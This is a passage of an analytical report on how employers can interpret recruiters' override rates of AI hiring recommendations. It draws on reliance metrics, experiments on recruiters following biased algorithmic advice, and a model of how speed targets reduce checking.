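An experiment with a control group avoids this problem. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) reports one from an online labour market. Employers who received recommendations filled 20% more of their technical vacancies than the control group did, and there was no evidence that they hired fewer people who had not been recommended. The experiment did not address gender parity. To find out whether its list changes recruiters' later searches, Jobindex would need a similar experiment that withholds the list for some jobs at random.

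Other field evidence points the other way. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using its employment records and job applications. Diversity fell with algorithmic recruitment, which the paper attributes mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, and less to bias in the algorithm. Both results may be right, because Jobindex's recruiters were looking for people to invite, whereas the retailer was choosing among applicants. But an employer can't assume that adding a recruiter to the software will bring a shortlist closer to parity.

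The gender data are a smaller worry. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred missing genders from first names. About 41% of the CVs in the database have a self-reported gender, about 36% have an inferred one, and about 23% have neither. The name method was very accurate when they tested it on people who had reported their gender, and the trends held when they repeated the analysis with self-reported gender alone. Neither check covers the CVs without a known gender.

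Finally, Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. It records how candidates reacted to being contacted: about 15% responded positively, 14% negatively, and 71% not at all. Jobs with a higher parity ratio had very slightly more positive responses (a correlation of 0.067), so the data show no sign that contacting more women made candidates less interested. But a candidate who welcomes an invitation may still be wrong for the job, and the log doesn't record what the employer thought.

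## What a high or low override rate can mean

An override rate counts good and bad overrides alike. A recruiter who rescues a qualified driver from rejection adds one to the numerator, and so does a recruiter who turns down a qualified driver because his CV uses bold type. If somebody knew which recommendations were right, the rate would split into two parts:

$$\text{override rate} = e \cdot d + (1 - e) \cdot f$$

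Here $e$ is the share of reviewed recommendations that are wrong. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate, $f$, is the share of correct ones she overrides. The first term covers the overrides that fixed an error, and the second covers those that created one.

### Two reviewers with the same rate

Suppose two recruiters each review 200 recommendations and override 10 of them, but the second works with much worse software.

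| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 40 |
| Errors she overrides | 9 | 4 |
| False overrides | 1 | 6 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 10% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Correct if nobody had reviewed | 94% | 80% |
| Correct after review | 98% | 79% |

The second recruiter's overrides fixed four errors and introduced six, so her employer would have done slightly better to accept every recommendation unread. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, for a yes-or-no decision, accuracy after review equals the software's accuracy plus the correct overrides minus the incorrect ones. Review therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In their example, three out of ten recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overrides three. Depending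 on which three she picks, her final accuracy is 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

A reviewer who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones overrides both at the same rate. Then $d = f$, and her override rate is $f$ whatever the value of $e$. The software could make twice as many errors without changing her override rate.

An employer normally knows only the left side of the equation. Seeded cases, which are test applications with a known right answer, give estimates of $d$ and $f$, and the employer can then work out the software's error rate:

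$$e = \frac{\text{override rate} - f}{d - f}$$

For the first reviewer this gives (0.05 − 0.005) / (0.75 − 0.005), or about 6%, which matches her 12 errors in 200. The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, $d$ comes out too high and the software looks better than it is.

### Agreement and influence

Recruiters and software often agree by chance. If each picks 20 of 100 applicants at random, they will on average agree on 68 of them, 4 that both pick and 64 that both leave out, even if the recruiter never saw the software's list.

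Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for chance. If the recruiter and the software agreed on 90 of 100 applicants, and chance alone would produce 68 agreements, kappa would be (90 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But kappa doesn't measure influence. If the recruiter and the software both require a valid lorry licence, they will agree far more often than chance predicts without either affecting the other.

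To measure influence, an employer has to know what the recruiter would have decided without the recommendation:

$$\text{influence} = \text{agreement when shown} - \text{agreement when hidden}$$

Suppose a recruiter agrees with 92% of the recommendations she sees. If her unaided decisions would have matched 91% of them, the software hardly affects her. If they would have matched only 70%, it changes her decision in at least a fifth of cases.

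An employer can measure the software's influence on recruiters' decisions in two ways. In a blind review, the recruiter records her own judgement of a candidate before seeing the software's recommendation, so the employer can see which decisions changed. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, in which case the software would have more influence in ordinary use than the test suggests. The employer can instead show the recommendation for a random half of the applications and hide it for the rest. This avoids the first-answer problem but shows only the average effect. If the list is sorted, the employer also has to shuffle it, because a candidate's position reveals the rank.

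An experiment with French recruiters shows how much the comparison matters. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, used an online panel to find 694 people who screen applications at work, about half of them with at least three years' experience. Each participant read an advert for an HR manager and two short CVs, one a close match and the other less suitable, then rated both and chose the better one. A control group got no advice. The other four groups got correct or wrong advice from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm by a fictional start-up, "HR Predict".

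Without advice, 35.8% of participants put the unsuitable CV first. The share was 55.4% when the algorithm recommended that CV and 40% when the human expert did. Wrong advice therefore raised the share by about 20 percentage points if it came from the algorithm and about 4 if it came from the human expert. Treating the full 55.4% as the algorithm's influence would greatly overstate it, since more than a third of participants would have made the same mistake without advice. Correct advice from either source made no significant difference to participants' ratings.

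Yet participants said they trusted the algorithm less, rating the human expert's advice about 0.4 points more trustworthy on a nine-point scale, even when that advice was wrong. In a more recent experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system predicted how often they followed its advice, but explained only about 18% of the variation. Asking recruiters whether they trust the software therefore can't replace observing how they use it.

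Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux don't attribute the whole effect to automation bias. The two CVs were realistic and fairly close, so participants may have reasonably assumed that the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. Only 5% of participants regularly used such software, and 63.1% had never used it, so recruiters who see its mistakes every day may react differently. The paper also reports that more experienced recruiters were more likely to follow the wrong algorithmic advice, but that finding is shaky. Its statistical significance is borderline, and according to the text the analysis covers the 156 people who got the wrong advice, while the table lists 287 observations, the number who got any algorithmic advice.

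### Explanations for a low or high rate

A low override rate has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different in other data.

| Why the rate is low | What else the employer would find |
|---|---|
| The software is accurate | Reviewers who can't see the recommendations find few errors among those the recruiter accepted |
| Recruiter and software share criteria | Agreement stays high when the recommendation is hidden, whether or not the criteria are right |
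| The recruiter defers to the software | Agreement drops when the recommendation is hidden, even if she has plenty of time |
| She has no time | She closes applications after seconds, and catches more seeded errors when she has fewer to review |
| Overriding is costly | Her blind judgement differs from the recommendation, but she accepts it anyway |

When a recruiter and the software use the same criteria, their agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy. A second recruiter given the chatbot's criteria, including refrigerated loads, would also have agreed with the software. The blind reviewer should therefore work from the depot manager's own requirements.

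Deferring to the recommendation and avoiding the trouble of an override also look alike in a blind review, because in both cases the recruiter disagrees with the recommendation at first and then accepts it. A recruiter who defers has changed her mind. But if overriding means filling in a form and explaining herself to a supervisor, while accepting takes one click, she may accept and still think the driver deserves an interview. The employer can require a form of the same length for both choices and see whether overrides rise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes that reviewers give a documented reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. It also says that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where employers measure throughput.

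The manager who only glanced at the red scores may have been deferring to the software, short of time, or both. Employers could not consistently show the ICO how they stopped hiring managers from relying too much on the scores when many people applied.

A high rate is just as ambiguous:

| Why the rate is high | What else the employer would find |
|---|---|
| The software is poor | Other reviewers, without seeing the recommendations, side with the recruiter |
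| The recruiter knows something the software doesn't | Her reasons name facts missing from the application, and a colleague who learns them agrees |
| She distrusts the software | She overrides many correct seeded recommendations, but accepts the same advice from a colleague |
| She is biased | Her overrides favour one group among similar candidates, or change when only the name on the CV changes |

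The recruiter might advance a driver with a poor grade because his old depot manager told her he was the best driver there. The software didn't have that information, so her override is weak evidence about the model's quality. But a private tip can also hide favouritism, and drivers who don't know anyone at the company can't benefit from one. A written reason helps if it is specific enough for somebody to check, whereas "not a good fit" could stand for any of the four explanations.

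Even one recruiter's override rate can have several explanations. She may override the software on warehouse jobs, where she knows the work, and defer to it on accounting jobs, where she doesn't. An average of 8% could then combine 15% for warehouse jobs with 1% for accounting jobs, so it makes sense to split the rate by type of job before trying to explain it.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

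Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. The simplest way to measure it is to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because an overall score can improve without any sign that people have become better at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example. Adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

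Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that even separate figures mix reliance with coincidence. A recruiter who accepts a correct recommendation may have held the same view all along. They therefore have people decide once before the advice and once after it, and leave out the cases in which the first decision already matched the advice. Two ratios remain:

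$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to the correct advice}}{\text{wrong at first, advice correct}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept her own correct decision}}{\text{correct at first, advice wrong}}$$

In one experiment, 200 people recruited online had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong in half of the 16 cases. When the AI gave no explanations, people kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance) and switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance). The paper takes the first figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The second figure casts doubt on that, because it means people also kept their own wrong answer against correct advice 70.4% of the time. They stuck to their first answer about as often when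 the AI was right as when it was wrong, so they seem to have been stubborn rather than good at judging the advice.

When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same at 69.5%. People had become slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but their accuracy with the AI's help did not differ significantly from their accuracy alone in either group.

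*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with their own view. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls much the same thing the switch fraction. The 2024 paper then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

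Suppose the recruiter and the software disagree about 20 drivers. The software is right about 12 of them and the recruiter about 8, and for simplicity the applications contain enough information to tell which is which. The ideal decision-maker follows the software 12 times and gets all 20 right. Now take two real recruiters:

- Anna also follows the software 12 times, but only 7 of those are cases where it is right. She gets 10 of the 20 right. Her reliance level is perfect, and she loses all 10 cases by following the software on the wrong drivers.
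- Beth follows the software only 4 times, and it is right each time. She gets 12 right. She chose her 4 cases well, and loses 8 by following the software too rarely.

Guo and colleagues call Anna's problem discrimination loss and Beth's reliance loss. Changing how much Anna trusts the software wouldn't help, because she needs better information or more practice at judging applications. Beth may just need to know how often the software is right. Each gets 12 of these 20 cases right, the same as somebody who always follows the software.

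The framework measures losses in payoffs, so it can count some mistakes as worse than others. This suits hiring, where wrongly rejecting a driver may deprive him of a job, while interviewing an unsuitable one may waste an hour of the company's time. The formula doesn't set these weights, so someone has to decide how many wasted interviews are as bad as one wrongly rejected driver.

There is still no standard measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten looked only at whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third approach that also counts cases where the person and the AI agreed at first. Participants in 20 of the experiments were novices, so an employer can use the formulas but shouldn't expect similar numbers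 from its recruiters. The employer would also need to record recruiters' judgements before they see the AI's recommendations, which an ordinary override log doesn't contain.

### Setting a minimum override rate

A low rate may mean that nobody is really reviewing, so some people want to set a minimum. 4Spot Consulting's *Frequently Asked*, a guide for HR leaders, calls an override rate of 5% to 15% healthy. It says that a rate below 5% means reviewers are rubber-stamping, and a rate above 25% means the AI doesn't fit the employer's hiring criteria.

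Both reviewers in the first example would meet a 5% floor, including the one who missed 36 of 40 errors. A higher floor would make the first reviewer less accurate. To reach 10%, she would need 20 overrides, but her software made only 12 errors. Even if she caught all 12, the other 8 overrides would be wrong, and her accuracy would fall from 98% to 96%. If she picked the 10 extra overrides at random, it would fall to about 93%, below the software's accuracy alone.

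The results in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* imply that once the override rate exceeds twice the software's error rate, more than half of the overrides must be wrong, and the final decisions must be less accurate than the software's. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a minimum override rate of 5% guarantees this. If it is wrong 40% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override 40% of its recommendations, and the guide's upper limit would flag a mismatch but not show that her review was perfect. An employer might accept less accuracy to find more good drivers, but then it should ask for more promotions from below the cutoff, because a general quota also counts demotions.

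Demotions are also the easiest way to fill a quota. Say the recruiter has opened 60 applications and must override at least 10% of them, or six, but has made only three overrides that she believes in. She can turn down three more drivers she thought good enough, costing them interviews to make the review look independent. Or she can swap the drivers ranked 40 and 41, which counts as two overrides and changes very little. The quota is also easier to meet honestly when the software is bad, so if an employer bought a better product, its recruiters would fall short.

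*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about reviewing AI-written software, has a more defensible version. It compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. The comparison needs a fairly long run of decisions, because if 5% of recommendations are wrong, a batch of 20 still has about a 36% chance of containing no errors. In that case, a careful reviewer would rightly accept the whole batch. Matching the two rates isn't enough either. If the second reviewer raised her overrides from 10 to 40 to match her software's error rate, but chose them at random, she would catch about 8 errors and make 32 new ones.

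A low rate is more useful as a reason to look at individual cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with qualitative case reviews, since a high rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Such an audit would quickly distinguish the two reviewers, who each accepted 190 recommendations. In a random sample of 30 from each, a competent colleague working blind would expect to find at most one error by the first reviewer and five or six by the second.

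## Testing whether reviewers resist a biased recommendation

An audit that checks one recommendation at a time can miss a biased one. Suppose the haulage company has one interview place left and two equally good drivers, Gary and Jamal. The software recommends Gary and the recruiter agrees. Neither choice is a mistake, and a colleague reviewing the drivers blind might have picked Gary too. The bias shows only if the software keeps recommending people with names like Gary over equally good candidates with names like Jamal, and recruiters keep agreeing. Researchers test whether recruiters would do so by running experiments in which they control both the candidates and the recommendations.

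### An experiment that forces a choice

The University of Washington study mentioned earlier, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and got usable data from 528. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview before the CVs disappeared. The researchers chose this limit, about a minute for each qualified candidate, to match the pace of real screening. Eight of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight were badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. The paper calls these high-status and low-status jobs.

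Two of the five candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All were men, and their names and memberships (treasurer of an Asian student union, for example) signalled their race. The fifth candidate was of another race, and his CV was for a different occupation. Choosing three of the four qualified men meant taking two of one race and one of the other. A participant could choose equal numbers only by including the unqualified man, and the researchers treated his inclusion as a failure to pay attention and discarded the trial.

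The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 trials (15%) for this reason, and another 429 because the simulated AI had recommended candidates in the wrong proportions in the first wave of the experiment. That left 1,526 trials.

To make the qualified candidates equal, the researchers had ChatGPT-4o write eight work histories per occupation, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. Each history got only about five ratings, and the four histories for home health aides still differed noticeably, so the candidates were only approximately equal.

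The AI's advice was a green tick or a red cross beside each name. Every participant did one trial without advice and then three with it, in random order:

- In the neutral trial, the AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate.
- In the moderately biased trial, it favoured one group about as often as three real language models had when the researchers ran the same kind of CVs through them. For high-status jobs, these models favoured white candidates about 74% of the time on average, from 61% against Hispanic candidates to 84% against Black candidates. Other participants got the same bias in reverse.
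- In the severely biased trial, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

In the neutral and severe trials, the AI recommended two people but participants had to choose three, so everyone had to pick at least one person marked with a red cross. Even someone who followed severely biased advice as closely as possible overrode one of the five recommendations, a rate of 20%, which would easily meet a 5% minimum. Someone who picked mostly from the other group overrode three, or 60%.

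### What the participants chose

The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose two white candidates and one non-white candidate.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Neutral | 0.488 | 0.537 |
| Moderately pro-white | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Severely pro-white | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Severely pro-non-white | 0.093 | 0.138 |

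For high-status jobs, participants without advice were about as likely to choose either majority, and neutral advice made no difference. Biased advice moved them a long way in whichever direction it pointed. Under severe bias, they stopped about ten percentage points short of the AI's own 100%. (The paper prints this gap as −0.96 for the pro-white case, which should be −0.096.)

The results for low-status jobs are similar, but the baseline is less certain. The probability was 0.414 without advice and 0.537 with neutral advice, a difference of 12 percentage points that is not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people chose all groups equally without AI is therefore better supported for high-status jobs.

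The evidence is stronger for severe bias than for moderate bias. All eight comparisons of severely biased advice with no advice or neutral advice were significant, but only five of the eight for moderate bias were. Even the drop from 0.488 to 0.250 fell just short of significance (corrected p = 0.065). Under moderate bias, participants' choices came within about one point of the AI's rate for high-status jobs, which Wilson and colleagues describe as very close adherence. But they compared overall rates, which can match even if people don't follow the advice every time.

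After the trials, participants rated the quality and importance of the AI's advice. Those who rated it poor had still shifted their choices towards it. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than without advice.

Among participants who said the advice was not important, severe bias that fitted racial stereotypes changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49 points. The stereotyped advice favoured white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise stereotyped bias more easily. That seems plausible, but each participant saw bias in only one direction, so the comparison is between different people, and this part of the analysis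 was exploratory. Participants also rated all the advice together at the end, so some may have decided it was poor only after following it.

### What the 90% means

In March 2026, TechRepublic covered the study under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026), but the researchers had not selected the participants for being recruiters. The largest group, 39.2%, reported a little experience in hiring or managing people. Experience had no detectable effect on their choices, so professional recruiters might behave the same way, but the experiment didn't test that.

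The 90% also applies only to severe bias and high-status jobs. For low-status jobs, the figure was about 85%. Under moderate bias, the condition based on real models, it was 75% for high-status jobs. The University of Washington press release limits the 90% to severe bias, but describes it as how often choices followed the AI's picks, without subtracting the choices people would have made anyway. About half of the participants would have chosen a white majority without any AI, so by the previous section's measure of influence, severe pro-white advice changed the outcome in about 41% of cases (90.4% minus 49.3%).

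If participants choose a white majority 90.4% of the time, white candidates get an average of 1.904 of the three interview places, or about 63%, not 90%. Their share can't exceed 67%, because a white majority means two places out of three. A 63% share is still a large advantage among equally qualified men, because it gives each white candidate a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate a 55% chance.

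When simulated AI recommended candidates from only one racial group, about nine in ten online participants chose a majority from that group, compared with about half without AI.

Norton adds that the biased advice changed what reviewers thought a qualified candidate looked like. The experiment can't show this, because participants chose candidates but never rated them. They may have thought all four were equally good and used the green ticks to break the tie. That is sensible for one reviewer with a minute per CV and no other information, but it becomes harmful when many reviewers do it and the ticks keep going to the same group.

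The researchers had matched the qualified CVs, so reviewers could follow the AI without passing over a better candidate. The experiment therefore shows that people pass on a machine's bias when candidates are equal, but not that they ignore evidence that one candidate is better. It also can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because recommending one of four equally good candidates isn't an error that a reviewer could catch by reading the CVs.

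To test whether people ignore evidence, an experiment needs candidates of unequal quality. The experiment with French recruiters had them, and wrong algorithmic advice raised the share of bad choices by about 20 percentage points. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports another such experiment on personnel selection, in which wrong advice also harmed people's decisions and explaining the advice did not prevent the harm. The 20 points in France are about half the 41 points under severe bias. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it is plausible that people resist advice more when they have a reason to.

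### Taking an implicit association test first

An implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures using two keys. In one round, white faces share a key with words such as "capable", and Black faces share the other with words such as "incapable". Another round reverses the pairing. Someone who is faster in the first round is scored as associating competence more strongly with white people than with Black people. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

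Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to take a five-minute test either before or after screening CVs. Participants who took it first chose more candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes. For high-status jobs, their preference was 13.0 percentage points higher for Black candidates and 12.7 points higher for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the difference was in low-status jobs, where preference for them was 12.6 points lower.

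Taking the test first seems to have changed how much a job's status affected people's choices (the interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, p = 0.006). But none of the pairwise comparisons was significant, so the 13% isn't an established effect for any particular job or group.

It is also doubtful whether the test made anyone more resistant to the AI. If it had, its effect should have depended on what the AI recommended for each type of job, but that three-way interaction was not significant (p = 0.62). The paper nevertheless concludes that such tests can make people more resilient to biased recommendations. Norton goes further, reporting a 13% increase in selecting candidates the AI was biased against. But that figure comes from all the trials together, including those without AI advice. The analysis also grouped candidates by whether they fit a stereotype,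 and in many trials the AI favoured those who didn't.

If the test nudges people towards candidates who defy stereotypes, it would counteract an AI that prefers white managers and reinforce one that prefers non-white managers. Test scores didn't predict participants' choices, so any benefit probably came from the reminder about stereotypes and not from what the test measured. Participants who had just sorted Black and white faces may also have guessed what the experiment was about. An employer that wants to use the test could first give it to a random half of its recruiters and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

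### Experiments in which people corrected the machine

In other studies, people have corrected biased advice, or corrected it from one model but not another. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers eight real biographies with the names and job titles removed. The workers had to pick out, for example, the four surgeons from a mix of four surgeons and four physicians, so every choice had a right answer. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. Without advice, people got 52% to 61% right, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% for guessing.

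Some workers got advice from a neural network, some from a simpler "bag-of-words" model that weighs individual words, and some from a coin flip. The screen looked the same in each case. Advice from the two models raised workers' accuracy to 61% to 75%, below the 78% to 89% that the models scored alone. Workers helped by the neural network showed no significant gender gap in any occupation. Those helped by the bag-of-words model correctly identified male surgeons 16 percentage points more often than female surgeons, and female paralegals 15 points more often than male paralegals.

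The results don't clearly show that people corrected the neural network's bias but passed on the bag-of-words model's. According to the paper's text, the neural network had no significant bias, in which case there was nothing to correct, but the paper's table marks a significant bias in three of the six occupations. The bag-of-words model may also not account for all of the 16-point gap in favour of male surgeons, because coin-flip advice produced a gap of 13 points.

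The figures on wrong advice are more useful for judging a review. People overrode only 19% to 30% of the bag-of-words model's errors, compared with 34% to 50% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simpler model's reasoning is easier for people to follow, which makes its mistakes more convincing. They collected the data in 2019, and neither model resembles a current language model. Still, the result suggests that recruiters could catch fewer errors after their employer switches models, even if nothing on the screen changes.

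People corrected the bias more clearly in an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), *Michael is better than Mehmet*. They showed 260 German-speaking participants, most with no HR experience, eight applicants for each of two jobs. Each applicant had a photo, a name, a few lines of qualifications and a suitability score, which participants could change with a slider. The applicants came in equally qualified pairs. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants about ten points lower than their German counterparts.

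Participants who saw the biased scores changed them by about a quarter more than the control group did. On average, they raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the German applicants' scores. But the control group also changed scores, and after allowing for that, the averages suggest that participants closed only about four points of the ten-point gap.

Participants could correct scores without recognising discrimination. When asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, only 41% of those who saw the biased scores said yes, compared with 12% of those who saw the fair ones. People who noticed the bias had not changed the scores more than people who missed it, but they were more often dissatisfied with the algorithm's final selection, which never included a Turkish applicant. Wilson and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people rely less on AI when they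 notice its bias, which is true of the final selection but not of the scores. Perhaps many participants saw that one man's score was too low for his experience and corrected it without asking why.

*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* reports a German experiment on explaining AI recommendations. Participants without recommendations chose many candidates of foreign origin, but participants were less likely to choose such a candidate when the AI recommended them. The paper suggests algorithm aversion as the reason. An employer therefore can't assume that software tuned to favour an under-represented group will lead recruiters to choose more of its members, even though Wilson's participants followed advice of that kind.

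### Why the results differ

| Study | Evidence against the advice | What people could do | What happened to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | None, since the qualified CVs matched | Choose three of five | Most of it passed through |
| Peng and colleagues | Biographies with a right answer that people struggled to find | Choose four of eight | Depended on the model |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Equal applicants with unequal scores on one page | Adjust every score | People corrected part of it |

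Participants who saw all eight applicants and their scores together could compare Michael with Mehmet and see that the scores were inconsistent. Wilson's participants had no such mismatch to find, because two green ticks for two qualified white men look reasonable and each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. A recruiter who uses the same software for months has more chance to spot a pattern if she looks back over her decisions.

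The response format also matters, because a slider allows a partial correction, whereas a choice of three candidates has to favour one group or the other. If participants close four points of a ten-point gap, the Turkish applicant is still six points behind an equally qualified German applicant. An employer that then interviews only the top scorers may shortlist the same people as before, which would pass on the bias in full. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because the final selection was fixed in advance, regardless of how participants changed the scores.

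The studies also use different measures of bias. Wilson's team counted racial majorities, Peng's team compared how many qualified men and women people found, and the German team looked at changes to scores. Denier and Hu reviewed research on AI hiring and inequality and found that disciplines also differ in how they conceptualise the main concerns.

Field evidence has the advantage of recording decisions by real managers, who know the people they choose will turn up for work. Bursell and Roumbanis attributed the Swedish food retailer's fall in diversity mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, which testing the algorithm alone would have missed. They use the term "meta-algorithmic judgment" in analysing how recruiting managers respond to such software. But researchers comparing two recruitment methods cannot show the same manager the same candidates with different advice, as they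 could in an experiment. The Jobindex figures have the same limitation.

Reading time may also explain part of the difference. Wilson's participants lost sight of the CVs after four minutes, while Peng's were told to spend five to ten minutes on eight short biographies. Neither experiment varied the time, so we can't tell how many more people would have resisted the advice with longer to read.

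## How speed targets change review

An employer can cut the time a recruiter spends on each CV without ever setting a limit, simply by judging her on speed.

### What employers measure

Suppose the haulage company opens a vacancy on 1 June, a driver applies on 8 June, and he accepts an offer on 29 June. The time to fill is 28 days, counted from the opening of the vacancy, and the time to hire is 21 days, counted from his application. Employers start and stop counting at different events, so comparing two companies' figures is risky.

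| Metric | What it measures | Whose pace it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill | Days from opening the vacancy to an accepted offer | Recruiter, depot manager and candidate |
| Time to hire | Days from the application to an accepted offer | The same three people |
| Time to first decision | Days from the application to an advance or a rejection | Mainly the recruiter |
| Applications reviewed per hour | Decisions recorded in the system | The recruiter |
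| Vacancies closed per month | Jobs filled | Recruiter and depot manager |

A head of HR is typically responsible for time to fill across the company, while a recruiter is responsible for it on her own vacancies or applications. If an agency earns its fee only when a candidate starts work, its recruiters are under pressure even without a target, because a rival may place someone first. Recruiters also compare themselves with each other. In the study by Surati and colleagues, participants noticed coworkers closing cases faster, and one described her screening tool as a filter "so that it doesn't waste my time".

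Reading CVs is a small part of the time it takes to hire someone. At three minutes each, 60 applications take three hours of the 21 days it takes to hire the driver, and reading them twice as fast would save 90 minutes. But a recruiter with 20 such vacancies has 60 hours of reading, so the same change would save her 30 hours, most of a working week.

A recruiter can agree with the software in one click, but to override it she has to read the CV, write a reason and perhaps defend it. If an override takes eight minutes and her target is 30 applications an hour, or two minutes each, one override uses up the time for four applications. To stay on target, she has to approve the software's decision on the next three with a click each. She also loses time when she checks a decision and finds the software was right, because she can't know that until she has read the CV. Her manager will notice a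 late shortlist within days, but will probably never hear about a good applicant she rejected.

### When checking is worth the effort

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), sets out a model of this choice. Each candidate is either good or bad. The software sends the recruiter a signal $s$ between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher signals. The precision, $a$, sets how informative the signal is: at $a = 1$ it is pure noise, and as $a$ grows it approaches certainty. If half of the candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with signal $s$ is good is

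$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1} + (1-s)^{a-1}}$$

The recruiter can follow the signal or investigate. Investigating always reveals the truth but costs $C$, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. If she follows a recommendation that is 80% likely to be right, she can expect 0.8 of a correct decision. If she investigates, she gets $1 - C$ for certain, so checking pays only when $C$ is below 0.2. In general, she investigates only if

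$$C \le P(\text{good} \mid s) \le 1 - C$$

Outside that range the signal is so strong that she follows it without reading the application.

Dell'Acqua's paper is about software quality, and he doesn't apply the model to speed targets. But a target makes every minute of checking harder to spare, so it can be treated as a rise in $C$. The calculations below rest on that extension of the model.

Let $t$ be the signal at which a candidate's chance of being good is exactly $C$:

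$$t = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

If half of the candidates are good, the software alone is wrong in a share $(1/2)^a$ of cases. The recruiter investigates a share $(1-t)^a - t^a$ and leaves $t^a$ wrong. Her overrides are the errors she catches, $(1/2)^a - t^a$. (The paper's printed formula for accuracy uses $P$ for rejected candidates where it should use $1 - P$. These shares use $1 - P$.)

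With $a = 3$, the software alone is wrong in 12.5% of cases. If $C = 0.1$, then $r = 1/3$ and $t = 1/4$, so $(1/4)^3$, or 1.6%, of the final decisions are wrong. The table compares this with three other situations.

| | Light pressure | More pressure | Heavy pressure | Better software, light pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision $a$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cost of checking $C$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
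| Software alone wrong | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Investigated | 41% | 16% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Overrides / all recommendations | 10.9% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Overrides / investigated | 27% | 40% | 46% | 26% |
| Detection rate | 88% | 50% | 20% | 79% |
| Wrong after review | 1.6% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 0.7% |

An employer who knows only that recruiters override 2.5% of all recommendations can't tell whether 0.7% or 10% of the final decisions are wrong. The figure is 0.7% when better software needs few corrections and the recruiter makes most of them, but 10% when weaker software needs many and a recruiter under heavy pressure makes only a fifth of them.

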